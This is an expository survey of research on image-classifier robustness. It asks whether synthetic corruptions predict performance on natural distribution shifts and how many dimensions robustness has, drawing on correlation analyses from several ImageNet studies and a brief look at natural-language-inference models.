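Synthetic shifts take little work to make. A short program can blur all 50,000 ImageNet test images, whereas a natural test set requires people to find new images, label them and check the labels. Claim (a), that one shifted test set can stand in for the others, would therefore be most useful if the stand-in were synthetic. Under the Gaussian model, this would require corruptions and natural shifts to weaken similar patterns of features. In 2020, Taori and colleagues reported that robustness to the two kinds of shift is at most weakly related, while Basart and colleagues found cases where robustness to one carries over to the other.

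### Corrupted images and ImageNetV2

Taori and colleagues calculate effective robustness (ρ) on synthetic shifts the same way as on natural ones. They then correlate models' ρ on synthetic shifts with their ρ on ImageNetV2, leaving out the standard models, whose ρ is close to zero by construction.

The correlation with ρ on ImageNetV2 is 0.24 for ρ computed from average accuracy over all the corruptions and −0.05 for ρ computed from average accuracy under adversarial attacks. ρ on corruptions therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in ρ on ImageNetV2.

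A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has almost the same standard accuracy (75.8%) as a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes (76.2%). On corrupted images, the ResNet-50 is far ahead, with an average accuracy of 58.3% against 47.3%. On ImageNetV2, the ResNet-152 has the higher ρ, at 2.1 points against −0.1. This reversal counts against all three single-score claims, but 2.1 is the highest ρ among some 200 models, so luck may have inflated it.

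Sampling error could also explain part of the low correlation. Nearly all the values of ρ on ImageNetV2 lie between −1.4 and 2.1 points, and a single accuracy on that test set is uncertain by up to one point either way, which is enough noise to weaken any correlation. But sampling error can't be the whole explanation, because the same ImageNetV2 values have a correlation of 0.56 with robustness to one corruption, a change in brightness.

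### One corruption at a time

In an appendix, Taori and colleagues repeat the calculation for each synthetic shift and each natural shift. The table gives some of the resulting correlations. "Single frames" and "neighbouring frames" are the two tests on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

| Synthetic shift | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single frames | Neighbouring frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
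| Average of attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.61 | 0.15 |
| Repainted images | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.44 | −0.02 |

No synthetic shift in the table correlates highly with every natural shift. Adversarial attacks are the best predictor for neighbouring frames but useless for ImageNetV2, while brightness is the best for ImageNetV2 but poor for neighbouring frames. No synthetic shift has a correlation above 0.16 with ImageNet-A.

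The −0.61 for contrast is evidence against claim (c), that one quantity besides standard accuracy ranks models on every shift. Models that do unusually well on neighbouring frames tend to do unusually badly when contrast is low. Adversarially trained networks probably produce much of this pattern, since they do well on neighbouring frames but badly at low contrast.

These correlations also depend on details that have little to do with robustness. The survey includes most corruptions in two versions, the published ImageNet-C files, which are stored as JPEGs, and images altered in memory by the researchers' own code. The table uses the published files for the three individual corruptions. The correlation between Gaussian blur and ObjectNet is 0.40 with the files but −0.07 with the code, so a correlation of 0.4 in this table is weak support for using a corruption as a stand-in for a natural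 shift.

A correlation would not show that training against a corruption helps, either. Brightness is the best predictor for ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes has a ρ of −0.3 there, close to the plain ResNet-50's −0.4. Another network in the survey, trained on images with altered colour saturation, loses only 1 point of accuracy when saturation changes, compared with 12 for a plain network. But it loses 18 points on the neighbouring-frames test, where the plain network loses 19.

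Gu and colleagues had earlier found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy on colour corruptions. Taori and colleagues found correlations of 0.1 to 0.5 and offer two reasons for the difference. Gu and colleagues did not adjust for standard accuracy, which raises both scores, and they used less thoroughly cleaned video frames.

Training on corruptions clearly helped on one natural shift, the single frames from YTBB-Robust. There, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images has a ρ of 5.4 points and is 6.3 points more accurate than the ordinary network. For a network trained on a mixture of noise, low contrast, motion blur and compression, the figures are 4.8 and 5.0 points. The gains do not extend to ImageNetV2, where the two networks have ρ values of −0.2 and 0.1. Taori and colleagues do not explain the YTBB-Robust result. One possibility is that frames from online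 video are often compressed and slightly blurred, like the corrupted training images.

### Real blur

Basart and colleagues tested that kind of resemblance with the Real Blurry Images, photographs they found by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry". They compared error rates on these photographs with average error rates on ImageNet-C's four blurs (defocus, glass, motion and zoom). The table gives both as percentages, along with each network's error rate on the standard ImageNet images across all 1,000 classes.

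| Network | Standard error | ImageNet-C blurs | Real Blurry Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| + ImageNet-21K pretraining | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| + self-attention (CBAM) | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| + adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| + Speckle Noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| + Style Transfer | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| + AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| + DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
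| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

In the original paper, the ResNet-152 row gives the four blur errors on the wrong scale, and the latest version still has this mistake. The row lists errors of 67, 81, 66 and 74, which average 72, but states a mean of 58. The same four numbers appear elsewhere in the paper as corruption errors, which are error rates divided by AlexNet's. ResNet-50 has figures on both scales, so its row can be used to convert the ResNet-152 numbers back to error rates. This gives about 54, 66, 52 and 59, which average 58, so the stated mean is correct.

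The rankings on artificial and real blur agree closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Standard accuracy does not explain this agreement, since standard error has a rank correlation of only 0.47 with error on the real photographs. Speckle Noise, Style Transfer and the combination of DeepAugment with AugMix all make the network slightly worse on ordinary images but better on both kinds of blur. The objection that Taori and colleagues raise against Gu and colleagues is therefore weak here.

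The agreement supports only a limited conclusion, because it depends mostly on the best network and the two worst. The other seven lie within 2.7 points of one another on the real photographs, and with 1,000 images the sampling error is about 3 points either way, so their order is uncertain. The gains are also smaller on real blurs, where DeepAugment with AugMix reduces error by only 7 points, compared with 20 on the artificial ones.

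Blur is also well suited to a synthetic stand-in, because a defocus filter imitates the effect of a badly focused lens. The result justifies using artificial blur to compare models on real blur. Basart and colleagues conclude more broadly that ImageNet-C can track performance on real-world corruptions, but they did not collect real fog, snow or noise to check this.

### Renditions, scored both ways

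Unlike blurred photographs, the renditions in ImageNet-R do not resemble any of ImageNet-C's corruptions. DeepAugment and AugMix nevertheless reduce a ResNet-50's error on these renditions by 10.7 points. Taori and colleagues confirmed this result with their own score, effective robustness (ρ). On ImageNet-R, the augmented ResNet-50 has a ρ of 10.2 points, and a larger ResNeXt-101 with the same augmentations has a ρ of 11.2 points.

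One adversarially trained network and the best models trained with extra data score higher still, but extra data do not reliably help. Several networks trained on 100 million Flickr images or on the full set of ImageNet classes have a ρ near or below zero.

Across all the non-standard models, ρ on ImageNet-R correlates at 0.35 with robustness to corruptions and at 0.30 with robustness to attacks. Leaving out adversarially trained models and those trained on extra data raises the correlation with corruptions to 0.76. The remaining models mostly use special augmentations or small changes to the architecture. Robustness to corruptions therefore seems to predict ρ on ImageNet-R well within this group but poorly across groups. Taori and colleagues noticed this trend in the plotted results, so it needs confirmation on other models.

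Accuracy on artificial shifts can be a misleading guide to accuracy on natural ones when the models compared come from different groups. Two networks in the survey have the same standard accuracy, 82.69%. One is a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram photographs, and the other is an EfficientNet trained with AdvProp, a method that adds adversarially distorted images to ordinary training. The EfficientNet does better on corrupted images, with 64.9% against 60.8%. But on the renditions in ImageNet-R, Basart and colleagues measured an accuracy of 75.8% for the Instagram network, while no model in the survey trained without extra data exceeds 57.8%. The Instagram network therefore leads the EfficientNet by at least 18 points on renditions, probably because it saw many of them in training.

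### How both sides can be right

The two papers make different claims. Taori and colleagues deny that an average over many corruptions is a comprehensive measure of robustness, but they explicitly leave open that a particular synthetic shift may predict a particular natural one. Basart and colleagues set out to refute the hypothesis that methods for synthetic shifts never help on natural ones, which requires only a few counterexamples.

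The papers also emphasise different natural shifts, which explains most of the disagreement about DeepAugment. On Taori and colleagues' own measure, ρ, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix scores 14.2 points on ImageNet-C, 10.2 on ImageNet-R and −0.1 on ImageNetV2. The network and the measure are the same, so only the shift can account for the difference. If DeepAugment works mainly by making a network less dependent on texture, it may have little to correct in ImageNetV2's ordinary photographs.

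The choice of score matters more for larger models. A ResNet-152's error on Real Blurry Images is 4.4 points lower than a ResNet-50's, which Basart and colleagues count as evidence that size improves robustness. But its error on the standard test set is also 2.2 points lower. Effective robustness would include only the part of the 4.4 points that this better standard accuracy doesn't explain. No one has fitted a baseline for Real Blurry Images, so we don't know how large that part is.

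### Choosing corruptions to predict natural shifts

ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions were not chosen to predict natural shifts, and a different selection might do better. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, started with 40 candidates and measured how much each pair overlaps. For a pair c₁ and c₂, they trained one network on c₁, another on c₂ and a third on clean images only. The overlap is high if training on c₁ helps on c₂ almost as much as training on c₂ itself, and vice versa. If training on c₁ gives 60% of the benefit on c₂ that training on c₂ gives, and training on c₂ gives 40% of the benefit on c₁ that training on c₁ gives, the overlap is the average, 0.5.

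Laugros and colleagues sorted the corruptions into six categories with similar patterns of overlap: spatial transformations, blurs, changes of lighting, fine-grained artefacts, colour distortions and a mixed group. To check the categories, they tested 21 existing models on all 40 corruptions. The average correlation between models' robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 within a category and 0.10 across categories. So even among synthetic shifts, robustness to one kind only weakly predicts robustness to another.

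The next step was to draw thousands of random benchmarks from the corruption categories and correlate models' robustness on each with their robustness on five natural test sets. The average correlation rose with the number of categories covered: for benchmarks of six corruptions, it was 0.668 with two categories and 0.716 with all six. It also rose with the number of corruptions per category and fell when some categories had many more corruptions than others. The best combination was three corruptions from each of the six categories, which the table compares with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P.

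| Natural test set | Three from each category | Lower of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P | Higher of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.642 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.707 | 0.437 | 0.565 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.725 | 0.511 | 0.641 |
| ObjectNet | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.785 | 0.857 | 0.920 |

The new selection is better for filtered images, renditions and sketches, about equal for ObjectNet and clearly worse for ImageNetV2. Its average is the highest, at 0.748 against 0.702 and 0.650. The worse result on ImageNetV2 matters for claim (a) because it suggests that no single selection of corruptions is the best stand-in for every natural shift. The evidence is not strong, since a correlation of 0.75 from 21 models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89.

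All these correlations are much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, probably in large part because Laugros and colleagues measure robustness by the gap between standard and shifted accuracy. They acknowledge that this measure is fair only between models with comparable standard accuracy, and say that theirs qualify. Yet their models include a plain ResNet-18 and a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram photographs, whose standard accuracies Taori and colleagues list as 69.8% and 84.2%. On average over the corruptions in the Taori survey, the ResNet-18 loses 35 points and the ResNeXt-101 loses 21. The gap also tends to be larger for less accurate models on ImageNetV2. Differences in standard accuracy can therefore make the gaps on corruptions and natural shifts correlate even if the two kinds of shift have nothing else in common.

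For ImageNetV2, the correlations are 0.86 and 0.92 using the gap on the two older benchmarks, but 0.24 using effective robustness on corruptions. The two papers used different models and somewhat different corruptions, so the choice of score may not account for the whole difference. But it could explain why ImageNetV2 is the exception in the table. If the gap on ImageNetV2 depends almost entirely on standard accuracy, the best predictor is the benchmark that follows standard accuracy most closely, and a wider range of corruptions only makes the prediction worse.

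### Street scenes in bad weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) later examined the question for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. It took methods trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and compared their performance under ImageNet-C's types of corruption, at the middle severity, with their performance on ACDC, a set of real driving scenes in conditions such as night, snow and fog. It reports a very strong positive correlation between ACDC performance and average performance over all the corruptions, and a still higher correlation when each method's worst corruption is used instead of the average.

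The paper concludes that researchers do not need to photograph such conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) draws the same conclusion from nearly the same analysis. It also compares individual corruptions with the real conditions they imitate, such as artificial fog with real fog, and again finds positive correlations.

This extends the result on blurred photographs to weather and darkness, with newer methods and a different task. But both papers correlate performance itself, so a method that is better at segmentation in general will score higher on both test sets. The correlation may be strong for that reason alone, as Taori and colleagues argued about video. The ranking is still useful for picking the best available method for driving in fog, but the reason for the correlation matters to someone who wants to know whether a new training method makes networks more robust or just improves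 their performance overall.

The advice against collecting real images is also too general. The corruptions were designed to imitate conditions like those in ACDC, but none in ImageNet-C reproduces geographic differences, such as those between American and French shopfronts.

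## Correlations between test sets: counting how many dimensions robustness has

As with the street scenes, results on any two shifted test sets may be correlated only because some models are better in general. This ambiguity matters most for claim (c), that a single quantity besides standard accuracy orders models on every shift. To test that claim, researchers must first remove the part of each result that standard accuracy explains, then examine how the remainders are related.

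### Why raw correlations mislead

An invented example shows how much difference this step can make. The following figures are the accuracies, in per cent, of four models on an ordinary test and two shifted ones.

| Standard accuracy | Test one | Line for test one | Residual | Test two | Line for test two | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51 | 50 | +1 | 39 | 40 | −1 |
| 70 | 59 | 60 | −1 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
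| 80 | 69 | 70 | −1 | 61 | 60 | +1 |
| 90 | 81 | 80 | +1 | 69 | 70 | −1 |

The two shifted tests correlate at 0.98 because both mostly follow standard accuracy, so the correlation is not good evidence that they measure the same thing. The best-fitting line is standard accuracy minus 10 points for test one and minus 20 points for test two. Subtracting the line from each result leaves a residual, which is the model's effective robustness if these four models set the baseline. The correlation between the residuals, called a partial correlation, is −1, so every model that scores above the line on one test scores below it on the other.

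The 0.98 correlation is still useful for choosing between the weakest and strongest models, since the strongest scores higher on both tests. But it doesn't help identify which models do better than their standard accuracy would suggest.

In this example, one number per model describes both sets of residuals, since the residual on test one determines the residual on test two. Claim (c) still fails, because it requires models with more of the extra quantity to do better on every shift, and here the extra quantity raises one result and lowers the other. One-dimensional residuals are therefore not quite enough to establish the claim.

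Partial correlations also depend on the shape of the baseline. Test one's accuracies bend slightly upwards and test two's slightly downwards, so two gentle curves, one for each test, would fit all eight results exactly and leave no residuals to correlate.

### One dimension beyond standard accuracy

Djolonga and colleagues counted the dimensions of robustness using 39 models and 23 robustness metrics. The models fall into 12 groups, including ordinary ResNets and EfficientNets, networks trained with AdvProp, networks that first learned from unlabelled images, and BiT (Big Transfer) models pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21K or JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images. The metrics cover ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and the two video collections.

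The analysis has four steps:

1. For each metric, fit a straight line that predicts the 39 results from ImageNet accuracy alone.
2. Subtract the predictions. Each model now has 23 residuals.
3. Find the principal components of the residuals. The first component is the weighted combination of the 23 residuals that accounts for as much of their variance as possible. The second does the same for what remains, and so on.
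4. Shuffle each metric's values among the models, independently of the other metrics, and repeat the calculation 1,000 times.

The shuffling matters because, with only 39 models, some metrics will correlate by chance, and the first component will account for more variance than the others even if the metrics are unrelated. Shuffling removes any real relation between the metrics, so the first component's share of variance in the shuffled data is the share to expect from chance.

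If claim (c) is right, each model has one extra quantity r, each metric depends on r to some degree, and everything else is noise. The first component should then stand out, and the later ones should look like those of shuffled data. If robustness consists of several independent properties, several components should stand out. After accounting for ImageNet accuracy, Djolonga and colleagues found that only the first component was significantly above the chance level, and they conclude that the metrics span approximately one statistically significant dimension.

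This analysis provides the best evidence against the idea that robustness has many dimensions. It removes standard accuracy before looking for a pattern, which most surveys don't do, and it compares the pattern with chance. The models also differ in far more than size. The result counts against claim (b), under which only noise should remain after removing standard accuracy, and roughly matches what claim (c) predicts.

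A second analysis by Djolonga and colleagues had a similar outcome. They trained a simple classifier to predict which of the 12 groups a model belongs to, first from ImageNet accuracy alone and then with one or two robustness metrics added. Most metrics improved the predictions very little. The most useful ones came from video or newly collected images rather than from ImageNet. The best pair was ObjectNet and YouTube-BB, one of the video collections, though other pairs did about as well. However, the classifier had little data to learn from, with about three models per group, and it would miss differences between models in the same group.

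They also checked whether robustness predicts how well a model adapts to new tasks. For each model, they averaged all the robustness metrics and compared the result with its average accuracy on 19 tasks, ranging from flowers to satellite images, after further training on 1,000 examples from each task. The correlation was 0.73, but it fell to 0.12 when they subtracted ImageNet accuracy from the robustness average. Basart argues that standard accuracy deserves a single number because it predicts success on other tasks. By that criterion, average robustness does not deserve its own number, at least for these models.

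### What could have produced a single dimension

Differences in training data may explain much of the component. The smallest training sets contain a tenth of ImageNet, or about 128,000 images, while JFT has more than 2,000 times as many. Djolonga and colleagues separately pretrained a large ResNet on subsets of ImageNet-21K. Going from 1 million images to 13 million, with ten times as many training steps, reduced its error on all the shifted test sets by 20 to 30%. They also report that increasing the scale of models and data helps much more under shift than on ImageNet. Networks with more data would then be above the line on nearly every metric and networks with less data below it, which would produce one strong component. That component would reflect how these 39 models differ, and a collection that varied in some other way could have a different one.

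The component could reflect the kinds of images in JFT and ImageNet-21K rather than the number, because these datasets differ from ImageNet in content as well as size. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing the size of a training set without changing its distribution does not affect effective robustness.

The choice of metrics also favours a single dimension. The total of 23 probably counts each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions separately, alongside eight other scores. If so, nearly two-thirds of the metrics are corruptions, and the first component may largely measure robustness to altered images. The analysis also omits ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and embroideries and shows especially large departures from the accuracy line, so a dimension that mainly affects such images could hardly appear.

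Curved baselines are another possible source of correlated residuals. Djolonga and colleagues fitted straight lines to raw accuracies, without a logit or probit transform. Their models range from networks trained on a tenth of ImageNet to some of the best of their time, so any bend in the true relation would leave residuals. If several metrics bend the same way, their residuals will rise and fall together and appear in the analysis as a shared dimension. ImageNet-A is an obvious candidate because its curve bends sharply.

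The analysis may also have missed smaller dimensions. More than half of the 39 models belong to just two families, BiT and SimCLR (one of the methods that learn from unlabelled images), so they provide less information than 39 unrelated models would. The comparison with shuffled data is also strict for every component after the first. Suppose that all 23 metrics vary equally and that the first component takes 60% of the variance. In shuffled data of this size, the second component would take roughly a tenth of the total by chance. To exceed that, a real second component would have to account for more than a quarter of the remaining 40%. A property that strongly affected only two or three metrics might not reach this threshold.

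Djolonga and colleagues themselves caution that their results on the usefulness of metrics depend on the size and composition of their set of models.

### Fifty copies of the same network

Much of this uncertainty comes from comparing models that differ in many ways. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) instead compared models that were as alike as possible. They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with the same code and data, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters, among other things. They also fine-tuned one large BiT network, pretrained on JFT, on ImageNet 30 times, changing only the seed and how the new parameters were initialised.

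A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may rely on different features, like the two classifiers in the shape-and-texture example, and the standard test would not reveal the difference.

The table gives the average accuracy (in per cent) of each set of copies, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. All corruptions are at the highest severity.

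| Test | 50 ResNet-50s | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet but differ widely on pixelated images. The standard deviation there is 2.4 points, so the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 10 points apart. Sampling error on 50,000 images is only about 0.2 points at this accuracy, so it can't explain the spread.

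Standard accuracy hardly varies among the copies, so an ordinary correlation between two corruptions can be used in place of a partial one that controls for it. If the seed made some copies more robust in general, a copy that did well on pixelated images should also do well on motion blur. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between the ImageNet-C tests, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. This means that no correlation in the sample was stronger than about 0.28 if there were 50 copies, or about 0.36 if there were 30. The true correlations could be somewhat higher, but if a single quantity ordered the copies on all the corruptions, they would be much higher wherever the copies differ by more than sampling error. Claim (c) therefore fails for these copies, at least on corruptions as different as pixelation and low contrast.

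On ObjectNet, the copies' accuracy correlates with standard accuracy at 0.22 for the ResNet-50s and 0.47 for the BiT networks. The differences between copies are small there, but D'Amour and colleagues found that they are clearly larger than they would be if errors fell at random among the copies. On ImageNet, the differences are about what chance would produce. Two ResNet-50 copies also disagree on about half of the ObjectNet images, compared with a quarter of the ImageNet images from the same classes.

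Medical classifiers showed a similar pattern. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease differed only in the starting point of their final training, but their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, so this evidence is weaker than the ImageNet results, though D'Amour and colleagues found that the smaller sample did not easily explain the greater variation.

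### The count depends on the models

The number of dimensions depends on which models are compared, so a study can find one significant dimension among 39 different models while another finds many among 50 copies of the same model. Suppose that, after removing the effect of standard accuracy, differences in training data shift a model's results on two tests by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the random seed adds an independent deviation of 1 point on each test. Across models with different training data, the residuals on the two tests correlate at 25/(25 + 1), or 0.96. Among copies with the same training data, only the seed varies, so the residuals don't correlate.

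A count of dimensions across retrained copies of one network describes what the random seed can change, which someone about to deploy one of those copies needs to know. Across a mixed collection of models, the count describes the main ways the models differ, but small independent differences can't be distinguished from noise. This count is more useful for choosing between a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on JFT.

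Adding one kind of model can even reverse a partial correlation. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports all the scores of 55 models on ten test sets. Its tables include seven convolutional networks, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. The arrows lead from the normal version to the adversarially trained one, and all figures are accuracies in per cent.

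| Network | Standard accuracy | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 66.1 | 17.9 → 9.1 | 35.4 → 40.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.3 → 70.4 | 19.1 → 11.8 | 38.7 → 42.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2 → 72.4 | 20.0 → 13.0 | 40.5 → 47.2 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 81.5 → 70.1 | 22.9 → 11.0 | 44.2 → 42.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2 → 76.1 | 25.3 → 15.8 | 49.6 → 53.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 → 77.1 | 26.3 → 16.5 | 51.3 → 56.8 |
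| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 → 78.1 | 27.1 → 17.7 | 53.5 → 59.4 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ObjectNet for all seven networks and raises it on ImageNet-R for six. (The one that Basart and colleagues tested did worse there, but it had lost far more standard accuracy.)

These scores are enough to calculate the correlations between ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, using straight lines on ordinary axes. For the seven normally trained networks, the raw correlation is 0.996 and the partial correlation is 0.88. For all fourteen, they are 0.30 and −0.65. The negative partial correlation comes mostly from the adversarially trained ConvNeXts, which are about 2 points below the common line on ObjectNet and 7 to 12 points above it on ImageNet-R.

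The value of 0.88 is fragile because it comes from seven networks that all lie within a point of their line on ObjectNet. Analyzing only the normally trained networks would have suggested that a single extra quantity was enough for these two shifts. When the adversarially trained versions are included, the relationship reverses, and models that do better than expected on renditions tend to do worse than expected on ObjectNet. This reversal is more reliable than the 0.88 because the changes behind it are large and similar across architectures. Djolonga and colleagues had three networks trained with AdvProp but none with adversarial training alone, so their analysis was unlikely to show this contrast.

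### Hundreds of models and several measures

Hesse and colleagues compared 326 models, a much larger set that includes newer architectures. They scored the models on corruptions and on renditions and sketches, and also measured adversarial robustness, the share of standard accuracy that a model keeps under two kinds of attack. They covered six other properties as well, including standard accuracy, the number of parameters and how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

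Hesse and colleagues calculated rank correlations between all nine measures. Most of them, apart from confidence and model size, improve together, so there are few trade-offs. For example, among 25 models, learning first from unlabelled images and then training the whole network on ImageNet is associated with higher adversarial robustness (0.24 against 0.16), higher corruption robustness (0.73 against 0.67, not statistically significant) and a higher score on renditions and sketches (0.73 against 0.58). Standard accuracy also rises, from 0.81 to 0.84.

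Adversarial robustness is an exception, because its correlations with the other two robustness scores are not statistically significant. With 326 models, a correlation of about 0.11 would have been significant, so both must be very close to zero. If attacks count as a distribution shift, this is strong evidence against treating robustness as one property.

A near-zero correlation over a mixed collection can still hide strong relations within parts of it. Hesse and colleagues include networks trained with three modern recipes called A1, A2 and A3, possibly as many as 57 of the 326 models. Networks trained with A1 have almost the same standard accuracy as those trained ordinarily (0.80 against 0.79) and much higher adversarial robustness (0.47 against 0.12). But they score much lower on corruptions (0.06 against 0.50) and on renditions and sketches (0.31 against 0.52). The A1, A2 and A3 networks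 alone could cancel a positive correlation among the other models.

The corruption score of 0.06 is surprisingly low, implying that networks with 80% standard accuracy classify only about 5% of the corrupted images correctly. In Taori and colleagues' survey, even a plain ResNet-18 gets about 35% right. Hesse and colleagues suggest that long training makes networks fit the training distribution too closely, but the result needs independent confirmation before it can support strong conclusions.

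The comparison with vision-language models is easier to trust. These models learn from images paired with text and classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best. Compared with 24 corresponding ordinary models, they score much higher on renditions and sketches (1.00 against 0.56), about the same on corruptions (0.60 against 0.62) and lower on adversarial robustness (0.10 against 0.18). A single extra quantity would have to be higher in vision-language models to explain the first result, about the same to explain the second and lower to explain the third. Part of the advantage on renditions may come from similar pictures in the training data, though Hesse and colleagues found that vision-language models also outperform other models trained on similarly large datasets.

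All three robustness scores divide by standard accuracy, but this does not remove its influence the way a regression does. Better classifiers still tend to have higher robustness scores on renditions and sketches. The finding that most measures improve together is therefore compatible with both claim (b) and a shared quantity. Partial correlations over the same 326 models would separate these explanations and repeat the analysis by Djolonga and colleagues with eight times as many models.

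*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) correlates accuracy under attack with 106 benchmarks, which measure how closely models resemble human vision or how well they do on engineering tasks. A model's average score for human likeness is only weakly correlated with its accuracy under attack, but the correlations for individual benchmarks vary widely. Many of the benchmarks with strong positive correlations measure bias towards texture in some way. Chance would produce some of this spread, since about five of 106 unrelated benchmarks would pass the usual test of significance, but the concentration on texture suggests that chance is not the whole explanation.

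### The same method on language models

Researchers have also used partial correlations to study language models. In this field too, they often test a model on one shifted dataset and assume that the result holds for others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They took seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each on a few examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI, and tested it on that dataset and seven others. Some of these seven contain ordinary sentences, such as material from science exams, and others contain traps for models that rely on superficial cues.

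They calculated partial correlations as in the invented example, but across the checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) of one model at a time, and with fitted curves as baselines. Using straight lines instead changed the results only slightly, so the shape of the baseline seems to matter less here than it could in the image studies.

The largest model in each family usually does best, but success on one shifted dataset does not reliably carry over to the rest. The partial correlation between two datasets may be strongly positive for one model and negative for another, and these correlations do not become stronger in larger models. The best OPT model trained on SNLI reaches 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs with rearranged words, where guessing would give 50%.

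Boglioni and colleagues conclude that evaluations need several shifted datasets. Their checkpoints are closely related models, like the copies in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, so the lack of a common dimension is weak evidence of how very different language models would compare. Some of the irregularity may also be noise. The OPT models score close to chance on several of the datasets, where changes between checkpoints may be mostly random. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, and two unrelated series that drift slowly can easily have a strong positive or negative correlation.

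## Images varied one factor at a time, and several at once

A network may do badly on ObjectNet because of the viewpoints, the cluttered rooms or the cameras, and we can't tell which from its score. Even ImageNetV2, which repeats the original collection procedure, differs from the original test set in several small ways at once. Djolonga and colleagues found that larger networks and more training data helped on all their shifted test sets, but they couldn't tell why from the scores.

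The usual remedy is to change one factor, such as the size of the object, and keep the rest of the image the same. StreetView StoreFronts and DeepFashion Remixed approximate this with sorted photographs. Photographing hundreds of objects at every size, position and angle is impractical, so researchers have also pasted objects onto backgrounds, labelled the variation in existing photographs by hand, or generated new images.

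The three single-score claims make different predictions for such images. If standard accuracy determines accuracy under every shift, models should rank in the same order whichever factor varies and however much. If accuracy under shift also depends on one other quantity, the ranking may change between shifts, but two models with equal standard accuracy should keep the same order under all of them.

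### Objects pasted onto backgrounds

Djolonga and colleagues built the SI-Score dataset by cutting 614 objects, belonging to 62 ImageNet classes, out of photographs and pasting each onto two backgrounds. They chose the backgrounds from 867 nature photographs, leaving out any with a prominent animal or person.

| Factor | Values | Kept the same | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1% to 100% of the image area, in steps of 1% | upright, in the centre | 92,884 |
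| Position | 441 points on a grid | upright, 20% of the area | 479,184 |
| Rotation | 18 angles, 20 degrees apart, at four sizes | in the centre | 39,540 |

They tested a ResNet-50 and a ResNet that is deeper and three times as wide. They pretrained each on between 1.3 and 13 million images from ImageNet-21K, then trained it further on ImageNet. To measure how much position matters, they divided the accuracy at each position by the accuracy at positions where the network does well. They made similar comparisons for size and rotation. With more pretraining data, accuracy became more even across positions, angles and sizes, especially in the larger network. For size, the gain was greatest for objects that cover 10 to 20% of the image.

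Improvement on three factors at once is what we would expect if robustness were a single quantity, and it fits the one dimension that Djolonga and colleagues found among their robustness metrics. But better standard accuracy could also make the results more even. Suppose that, for every network, objects in a corner are harder than objects in the centre by one unit on the probit scale. A network with 80% accuracy in the centre then has 44% in the corner, a ratio of 0.55. A network with 90% in the centre has 61% in the corner, a ratio of 0.68. The second network looks less sensitive to position, even though the gap on the probit scale is the same for both.

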